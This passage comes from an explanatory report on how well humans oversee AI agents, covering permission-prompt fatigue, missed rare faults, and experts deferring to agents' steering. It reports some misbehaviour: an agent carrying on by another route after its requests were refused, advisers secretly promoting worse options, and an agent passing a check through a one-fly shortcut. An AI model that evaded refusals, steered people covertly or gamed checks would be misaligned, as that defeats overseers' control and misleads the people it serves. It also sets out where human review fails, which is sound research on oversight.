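| Low prevalence | One fault in 1,000 actions | The reviewer expects no fault, so wants more evidence before objecting and stops looking sooner |

A busy engineer may face all four at once and call the result fatigue, but the remedies differ. For example, more time per prompt may help someone who is rushed but do little for someone who no longer expects to find a fault.

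### Sixty seconds of permission prompts

In a browser game released in 2026, players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run at six seconds each. Players missed a third of the threats on average. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35.0% of scope violations, such as reading a file of cloud passwords.

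Players did worst when a dangerous command had a familiar name. Almost 65% approved "npm run analyze", which normally runs a harmless script. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the script's code appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt.

Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output. That command starts with "rm -rf", as does the one that wipes the disk, so players may have caught some destructive commands just by recognising how they start. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

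The game cannot show how much of this was due to time pressure, because nobody played without the clock. Players chose to take part, and knew that they were looking for dangerous commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, so suspicion paid off far more often than it does at work. With the same clock and rarer threats, players might have missed many more. On the other hand, engineers working on their own projects would know which scripts and files to expect. A few players also submitted faked scores, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*

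Miss rates rose towards the end of runs, which the game's author suggests may reflect players rushing to fit in more commands. A one-minute run is too short to show much about tiredness. The comparison between commands is more useful, since players had the same time limit for all of them.

### Experiments that vary the time limit

Researchers who assign time limits have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and every participant worked under all three limits. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

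Participants changed their first answer on 17.7% of trials in the two-second condition and 14.8% in the ten-second condition. Their first answers were worse under time pressure, so an accurate system disagreed with them more often. This could explain the difference even if they trusted the system no more when rushed. Following the system helped on average, and accuracy improved most in the two-second condition.

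When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. This is consistent with rushed people accepting more errors, but the system made only two errors per condition, and the differences were not statistically significant.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted how often an expert's estimate moved from the correct to the wrong side of a clinically important threshold after the expert saw a mistaken AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. Each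 set of 280 includes many assessments where the AI was right, so mistaken estimates misled experts more than 7% of the time.

When following the AI led experts into an error, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and they varied widely. The evidence that the countdown increased deference is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

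A deadline may also weaken some biases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that experts followed mistaken AI estimates most closely when these resembled their own mistakes, and that this tendency was weaker under the countdown. Results vary across experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when they had more time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), pressure could make people's reliance on AI advice either more or less appropriate. In one condition, the pressure came from a bonus for correct answers within a time limit.

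More time may help only if reviewers use it to think for themselves. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay giving a reasoned decision based on a set of documents. People who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the work of people who began alone but hardly helped the others. Writing an essay differs from checking for errors, but the result is a reason to doubt that a reviewer who starts from the agent's summary will gain much from a longer deadline.

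### More decisions than minutes

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on workload as an inequality. If *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* the reviewer's available time, then real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

An engineer who takes 30 seconds to review a prompt needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to review 400. If she has one hour, she can spend nine seconds on each prompt, or review 120 properly and approve the rest without reading them.

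A manager may not notice that overworked reviewers are missing more faults, because organisations see the faults that reviewers catch and seldom those they miss. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them faulty, and reviewers catch six. If the company doubles its use of the agent and the overworked reviewers' catch rate halves to 30%, they still catch six faults a month but miss 14 instead of four.

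People also respond to overload by changing how they review. Of the 16 users screened for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Hackathon participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) said they preferred small pieces of AI-written code that they could check, but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. Refusing requests can also add to the work. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several, but the agent carried on by another route.

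Time on watch is a separate problem because attention can fade even when there is little to do. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention comes from research on this kind of monitoring. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The half-hour limit therefore applies more directly to watching an agent's trace scroll past live than to approving its actions, since a permission prompt stays in place until it is answered, much like the radiologist's image. For prompts, the closest evidence is the decline among Anthropic's testers, which may have causes other than tiredness.

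### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which recounts this experiment, lists later studies that found the same low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage, and signs of disease in mammograms and skin lesions. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The effect is well replicated in visual tasks, but it may be larger or smaller when people read commands or code.

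Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people mainly raise their threshold for reporting one (*c*), while their ability to recognise one (*d′*) stays largely unchanged. A leading theory adds a second threshold, which determines how long people search before giving up.

Raising the threshold is partly sensible. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

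*c* = ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / *d′*,

where *p* is the prevalence of faults and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all actions are faulty and both errors are equally costly, the best *c* is 0. If one action in 100 is faulty, it is about 2.4 for a reviewer with Maya's *d′* of 1.9, and she would catch only 7% of faults. An organisation that asks its reviewers to be right as often as possible is therefore asking them to miss nearly every rare fault. To justify a *c* of 0 at that prevalence, a miss has to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

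The effect also depends on what people learn about prevalence. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which it appeared only when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback may work by teaching people that targets are rare, and telling them so can be enough. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. The students got no feedback in the main task but knew that only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, and they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

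Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Rest might help if lapses of attention cause most misses, but if the threshold is the main cause, a well-rested reviewer will still let rare faults through.

### What the reviewer learns from false alarms

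Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions, one of them faulty, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, she makes 0.6 real catches and about 50 false alarms, so about 1.2% of her objections are justified. The same reviewer would look far more competent in an experiment with frequent faults:

| Share of actions that are faulty | Real catches per 1,000 actions | False alarms per 1,000 actions | Objections that are justified |
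|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, as in the browser game | 204 | 33 | 86% |
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 50 | 1.2% |

If she answers 100 prompts a day at the lowest prevalence, she will raise about five false alarms a day and catch a real fault about once every 17 working days. This gives her reason to object less often, because each false alarm stops the agent and takes up her time, while approving almost always turns out fine. Of every 1,000 actions, she approves about 949, of which only 0.4 on average are faulty, and she may never hear about those.

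If the reviewer cuts her false-alarm rate to 0.5% without getting better at recognising faults, her catch rate falls from 60% to about 25%, and 95% of her objections are still mistaken. To keep catching 60% of faults and be right in half of her objections, she could wrongly reject only about one harmless action in 1,700.

Clinicians face a similar problem, called alert fatigue. When software warns them about many drug combinations that turn out to be harmless, they learn to dismiss the warnings, including the important ones. If an agent asks permission for every action and only one action in 1,000 is faulty, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are in effect false alarms.

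### Fewer prompts, breaks and planted faults

An automated check can reduce the number of prompts a reviewer sees and make faults more common among them. Suppose a check flags 89% of faulty actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, which are rates Anthropic has reported for different versions of its own check. Out of 10,000 actions with ten faults, the reviewer would see about 49, nine of them faulty, so the prevalence of faults would rise from 0.1% to 18%. If she still caught only 60% of the faults she saw, she would miss three or four of the nine. Blocking every flagged action would stop all nine but would also block 40 harmless actions. Asking the reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding most of those 40 blocks matters more than the extra misses.

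The direct evidence on whether fewer prompts improve judgement is discouraging but limited. In Yan's experiment, removing harmless prompts did not help people catch more of the excessive actions, although they spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. Part of that increase may be because the harmless prompts were quick to answer and had lowered the average. Excessive actions were common from the start, so the experiment could not show what happens when a check spares someone hundreds of prompts or makes very rare faults more common among the prompts that remain.

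The case for breaks is mostly inferred from vigilance research. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but did not test either measure. Slowing people down is not a reliable substitute. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms.

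Planted faults work in much the same way. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who competed for prizes by labelling images of blood cells on a commercial platform. Participants received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Of the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers randomly varied how many of the known images were cancerous. When 20% were, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer. They had mainly become more willing to flag cells. The extra false alarms are worth accepting to catch dangerous faults, but not trivial ones. The experiment did not test whether the method works when only one action in 1,000 is faulty.

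In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards also improved people's detection of rare targets, although prevalence mattered more than reward.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can reduce the share of faults caught. If each person catches 49% of faults independently, a majority of three catches slightly less than 49%, and larger groups catch even less. Epping and colleagues saw this pattern among the students who knew that only 10% of cells were cancerous. If one objection is enough to stop an action, three such reviewers would catch about 87% of faults, but they would also raise nearly three times as many false alarms as one reviewer, provided each reviewer rarely raises them.

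Epping and colleagues got better results by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They averaged nine people's estimates and used the images with known answers to correct for the tendency to guess too low. This reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and kept the false-alarm rate to about 3%. Collecting nine opinions per item may be practical for cell images that take seconds to judge. For an agent's actions, a company could probably do this only for the few that an automated check flags.

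## What expertise changes

If ordinary users miss many of an agent's mistakes, an organisation might ask experts to review its work instead, hoping they will catch more. Reviewers can have different kinds of expertise. Subject knowledge is the ability to do or judge the work itself. Experience with the system means knowing where this particular agent tends to go wrong. Training in reviewing means having learned how to check work, including what to test and when to object. A cardiologist may have decades of subject knowledge but no experience with the hospital's new AI and no training in checking its output.

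Healthcare organisations increasingly make this distinction. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists knowledge of the system as a condition of oversight, along with time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. The US health agency AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

Many studies of expert reviewers recruit only experts, so they can measure how many errors experts miss but not whether novices would have missed more.

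### Experts and novices using the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly compared twenty professionals with varying expertise in data science. The participants used the same agent on the same hiring assessment from a major US company, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to complete less so that they could break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output. Judging participants by the number of tasks they completed would therefore have undervalued the most careful ones.

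The comparison is small, and experts may differ from novices in other ways, such as how much they trust AI. It also concerns the validity of the finished work, which depends both on how people directed the agent and on how many of its mistakes they caught.

A much larger comparison has the same limitation. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, so the rating is closer to subject knowledge than to job title. The company then compared sessions with similar work, value and dates:

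| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone but novices) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If the same is true of reviewing, a company would gain more by keeping novices out of the reviewer role than by reserving it for its best engineers.

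However, the expertise rating partly depended on whether the user corrected the agent or vice versa, so the measure itself may account for some of the link between expertise and success. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. But passing tests did not expose the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, whose participants mostly rated themselves as intermediate programmers.

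Experts also had more to review. Each instruction from an expert typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 250 words a minute, reading that output would take an expert about 13 minutes and a novice less than three.

### An agent whose preferences depended on a coin flip

Across all these sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Some decisions about how to do a task, such as which statistical method to use, can determine its result. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter.

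In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, reported a test of that assumption. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what an intervention has caused. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by the 3% to 4% needed to justify it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each participant faced:

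| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
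| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, which the participants did not know. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, to never falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

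Because both options were defensible, the researchers could not measure deference by counting errors. They could not measure it by simple agreement either, because if an analyst and an agent both choose crop yield per hectare, the agent may have persuaded the analyst, or both may have thought it the better measure. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a coin flip to give some participants an agent that favoured yield per hectare and others an agent that favoured yield per unit of cost, regardless of the merits. Apart from chance, the groups differed only in the agent's preference, so a reliable difference in their choices must come from that preference.

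If *A* is one of the two options, the effect of the agent's preference is

share choosing *A* when the agent favours *A* − share choosing *A* when the agent favours the alternative.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants matched the agent's preference 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time, and the effect would have been zero. If they were equally ready to follow it towards either option, 86% would choose *A* when the agent favoured it and 14% would choose *A* when the agent favoured the other option, which gives the reported effect of 72 percentage points.

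Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four effects for analysis. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the agent's preference had no effect:

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
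| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The result for the final recommendation is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An exploratory analysis of so few people can pick up chance patterns, so this result needs to be replicated. If the finding holds, protecting only the final decision from the agent's influence is not enough.

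The agent influenced even participants who already had an opinion. When participants had taken a side and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time. When it agreed with them, they were 53 percentage points less likely to switch, which implies a rate of about 7%. But these cases were probably a minority, since KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

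Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else, and nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences.

People who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. Someone asked to justify a statistical method will naturally give reasons for the method rather than say where they heard them. But because justifications can leave out the agent's influence, an organisation cannot judge a reviewer's independence from a well-argued one.

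### Why deference is not the same as error

The 86% is not a miss rate, because the participants had no planted faults to miss. An analyst who knows nothing about farming and has an hour to finish may reasonably accept either of two sound methods. Using the agent may also have prevented errors. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the coin flips unless the researchers also randomly chose who worked without AI.

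The main problem with deference here is a loss of independence. With no assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, a manager may mistake their agreement for ten independent judgements when it mostly reflects one model's tendencies. A reviewer looking for mistakes in the ten reports would find nothing wrong with any of them.

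Deferring to an AI adviser is a mistake when it recommends a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. For each choice, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. Advisers secretly aiming to promote a worse option raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight times. Most people still called these advisers helpful. Because the experiment tested everyday choices rather than professional judgements, it cannot show how often the analysts would have accepted a bad statistical method.

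It is also unclear how much expertise protected the analysts from the agent's influence. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce it. But all 50 were practitioners, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Just under a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The analysts also knew the statistics but were new to agriculture. An agricultural economist might have had a firm view on how to measure productivity and defended it.

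The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but matters more for a *p*-value of 0.069. Some of the percentages also appear to leave people out, because 15% and 77% don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 50 but would fit 7 and 37 out of 48. Two missing people could not change the main result.

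A more important limitation is that the agent had instructions to argue for one side. Without those instructions, it might explain both options more often, and people might then follow it less. Anthropic employed two of the three researchers and funded the third's fellowship, but it sells the agent, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

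An experienced reviewer should also notice when a familiar system gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last stage, they also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

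The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last stage. The AI was always wrong in that stage, so they caught about 58% of its errors there. But only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

Some of the physicians' remaining errors may not have come from deferring to the AI. Heart sounds can be hard to classify, and mismatched cues presumably made them harder. To isolate the AI's influence, researchers would need to know how well physicians did on the same recordings without it.

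Keeping a tally of their disagreements with the AI might have helped the physicians notice the failure. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would disagree with a 90% reliable AI in about 26% of cases, and in 80% of cases if the AI were always wrong. An organisation that logged these disagreements could spot the change even if no physician did. Neely reports that the trial's researchers also favour monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

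The researchers also tried a remedy called cognitive forcing, in which physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last stage, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians, so the gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that judging first will protect reviewers from a failing system.

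All the participants were physicians, 38% of them still in training, so the trial shows how experts coped but not how much their clinical knowledge helped. The trial also tested only one skill in a laboratory task, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

### Teachers and graders

Judging before seeing the AI's assessment looks more promising in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each and could revise their own scores. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that the researchers had replaced some of its scores.

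The analysis covered 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. Experts disagreed with 44% of these errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. That is higher than the 0.6 for programmers judging assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, but well below Maya's 1.9. The experts' threshold (*c*) was about 0.7, the same as Maya's, so they were about as reluctant to object as she is but worse at telling correct scores from wrong ones.

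Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught 51% of scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh. The researchers had excluded errors that nobody could verify from the video, so the rates might be lower if those errors were included.

When the AI's score was a planted error, the experts changed only 21% of their own scores. Dong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people can detect a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already recorded their own scores, so keeping them was often the right response to a bad suggestion. Only about 17% of the changes, or roughly 11 of the 312 ratings, moved towards the planted error. Because everyone recorded their own scores first, the study cannot show whether the experts would have been more easily misled otherwise.

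Expertise in one subject may not carry over to another. One biology video in the study wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts, who specialized in teaching and not necessarily in biology, accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A software company could likewise choose the wrong reviewer by asking an excellent web developer to check an agent's changes to a database.

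Experts do not always defer to machines. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which education experts received identical grading recommendations randomly labeled as coming from an AI or a human grader. When a recommendation was harsher than the expert would have been, experts who thought it came from an AI raised the student's grade more than those who thought it came from a human. The resulting gap in how they treated students was 22% larger with the AI label.

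This is a relative difference, so its practical importance depends on the size of the original gap. It also concerns how readily experts intervened, not whether their corrections made the grades more accurate. Butler and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label on Microsoft engineers' ratings of code, so the label may matter more in some professions than in others, since graders, unlike code reviewers, are deciding whether a machine has been unfair to a student.

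### Training reviewers

Training could improve a reviewer's judgement or only make her more suspicious. If the experts in the teaching-video study had kept the same *d′* but lowered their threshold to 0, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors instead of 44%, but also rejected about 29% of correct scores instead of 10%. If a course had that effect, counting only the errors caught would show a large improvement, even though reviewers had become no better at telling errors from correct scores.

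The most relevant evidence so far is indirect. People did better in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me*, but either practice or suspicion could explain the improvement. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, frequent known examples mainly made people more willing to flag cells. The law students who checked default judgments all received the same 80 minutes of training, so their results cannot show what the training achieved. A convincing trial would compare trained and untrained reviewers who use the same agent, and would report both their false alarms and the problems they caught.

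Another option is to change what the agent presents. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent identify its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These ideas fit the finding that participants often did not ask about alternatives, but they may not help with errors the agent has not noticed. The heart-sound trial is also a reason to test them before relying on them.

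### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used, and Mitchell and colleagues extend this prediction to people who supervise agents. To measure this loss, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it, preferably alongside similar people who did not use it. Poor performance with an AI does not establish that people have lost skill. The physicians' accuracy fell to 58% because the AI had become less reliable and the last stage had become harder, not because they had forgotten how to interpret heart sounds during the experiment.

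Ma and colleagues' finding that gains in productivity can reduce understanding is closer to the prediction, but it concerns people's understanding of one piece of work. Someone who delegates an analysis may be unable to explain it but still able to do the next one alone. Usage data can't resolve the question either. Success rates in Anthropic's Claude Code sessions rose over seven months, but better models could have caused this even if users' own skills declined.

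Even a moderate drop in Maya's *d′*, from 1.9 to 1.5, would lower her catch rate from 60% to about 44% if her false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. Her manager would see the same number of objections to harmless actions and might not notice the extra misses.

The loss may also not affect every skill. An engineer who reads agents' code all day gets plenty of practice at reading code, but less at writing it or finding faults without help. The prediction is more worrying for people who start their careers with agents, because they may never acquire those skills. Testing them before and after would show no decline, so researchers would have to compare them with people who learned the work without agents.

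## How well study results carry over to real workplaces

Most experiments on overseeing agents last between a minute and two hours and use invented tasks. Before relying on the results, a developer needs to know whether people would behave the same way in their own jobs. Researchers use the term "ecological validity" for how well behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting the study is supposed to describe.

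Ecological validity is separate from whether a study shows that one thing caused another. Herdağdelen and colleagues set their agent's preferences by coin flip, so they could be confident that those preferences changed what the analysts chose. But the farming cooperative was fictional, and analysts whose own employer would act on the answer might have resisted more. Workplace records cover engineers on real projects, but engineers who choose one safeguard may differ in many ways from those who choose another, and those differences may explain the results.

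### How studies differ from work

| Feature | Typical difference from work | Probable bias in the catch rate | Evidence for that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers instead of trained reviewers | Too low | Indirect, from baggage screening |
| Stakes | A missed fault does no damage | Too low | Weak: rewards help people find rare visual targets |
| Ownership | Somebody else's project | Too low | Developers' own accounts only |
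| Prevalence | Faults in a fifth to a half of items | Too high | Strong for visual search, thin for commands and code |
| Duration | Minutes or hours instead of months | Too high | Mixed |
| Tools | No colleagues, project history or usual tests | Too low | Indirect |
| Being watched | Participants know that researchers are recording them | Too high | Some, from visual search |

Several of these judgements could be wrong for a particular study. Baggage screeners need initial and recurrent training to reach and keep a high detection rate, according to studies cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. But many people supervise agents at work without any training in it, so untrained volunteers may represent them well. Owning the project could make someone better or worse at oversight, because an owner knows which files matter but also wants the agent to finish.

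In an experiment cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people found more targets overall when researchers filmed them, but filming did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Yan's experiment could not show habits that take weeks to form, because participants supervised an assistant for only about 11 minutes. Claude Code's users, by contrast, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

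The sizes of these biases are unknown, so nobody can add them up to correct a catch rate. The catch rate from a study with untrained volunteers and frequent faults could be higher or lower than the rate in a real workplace.

A study with a biased catch rate can still compare two interfaces fairly. If participants have nothing at stake with either interface, the one that works better in the study may also work better in an office. The comparison fails when a difference between the study and the workplace affects one interface more than the other. For example, a list of the agent's assumptions helps only people who read it. If participants read it carefully because a researcher is watching, the study will overstate how much it helps engineers who skim.

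### What developers say they do

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described four shortcuts for checking an agent's finished work. They treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed.

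Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants about the limits of the automatic tests. Engineers at work may get no such warning, so the experiment may have made people more careful than they usually are.

How carefully the developers checked code also depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration. The same person may therefore have a much lower catch rate on a prototype than on code for a larger system. If participants in a study aren't told whether the code is a prototype, they have to guess how careful to be.

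Many of the developers had also planned the work with the agent, so they knew roughly what to expect when they reviewed it. Participants who receive an unfamiliar agent's work without this preparation may miss faults they would have caught in their own projects. But someone who helped write the plan may too readily assume that the agent followed it.

These interviews show which habits a realistic study should allow for, but not how many faults developers miss with each habit, since they could not report mistakes they had never noticed. The developers also delegated fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is one reason the developers rarely watched the agent live. People who give an agent a whole day's work may supervise it differently.

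### Right answers from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, conducted for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex perform ordinary laboratory tasks. Samir Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

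In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used only one fly. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's averages, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

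The same shortcut would have produced a wrong result with a less typical fly. An experiment that scored only final answers would still count accepting this work as correct and rejecting it as a false alarm. In a laboratory, the reviewer who rejected it did the better job, because other scientists have to be able to trust and repeat the method.

The project's lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. In another task, the agent labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The researcher first checks whether the traces of the left and right legs alternate, as they should in a walking fly. This exposes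 large mistakes but can miss a one-frame shift.

Even the simple check depends on knowing how flies walk. An experiment with an invented task, chosen so that anyone can take part, doesn't draw on this kind of knowledge and may underestimate what specialists would catch. Short tasks also leave out much of the reading that real oversight involves. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 29 minutes to read them.

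The laboratory is itself an unusual workplace, because its team was looking for failures and already knew the answers to the tasks. Most reviewers have neither advantage, so they would probably have accepted the result that was based on one fly.

### What usage records show

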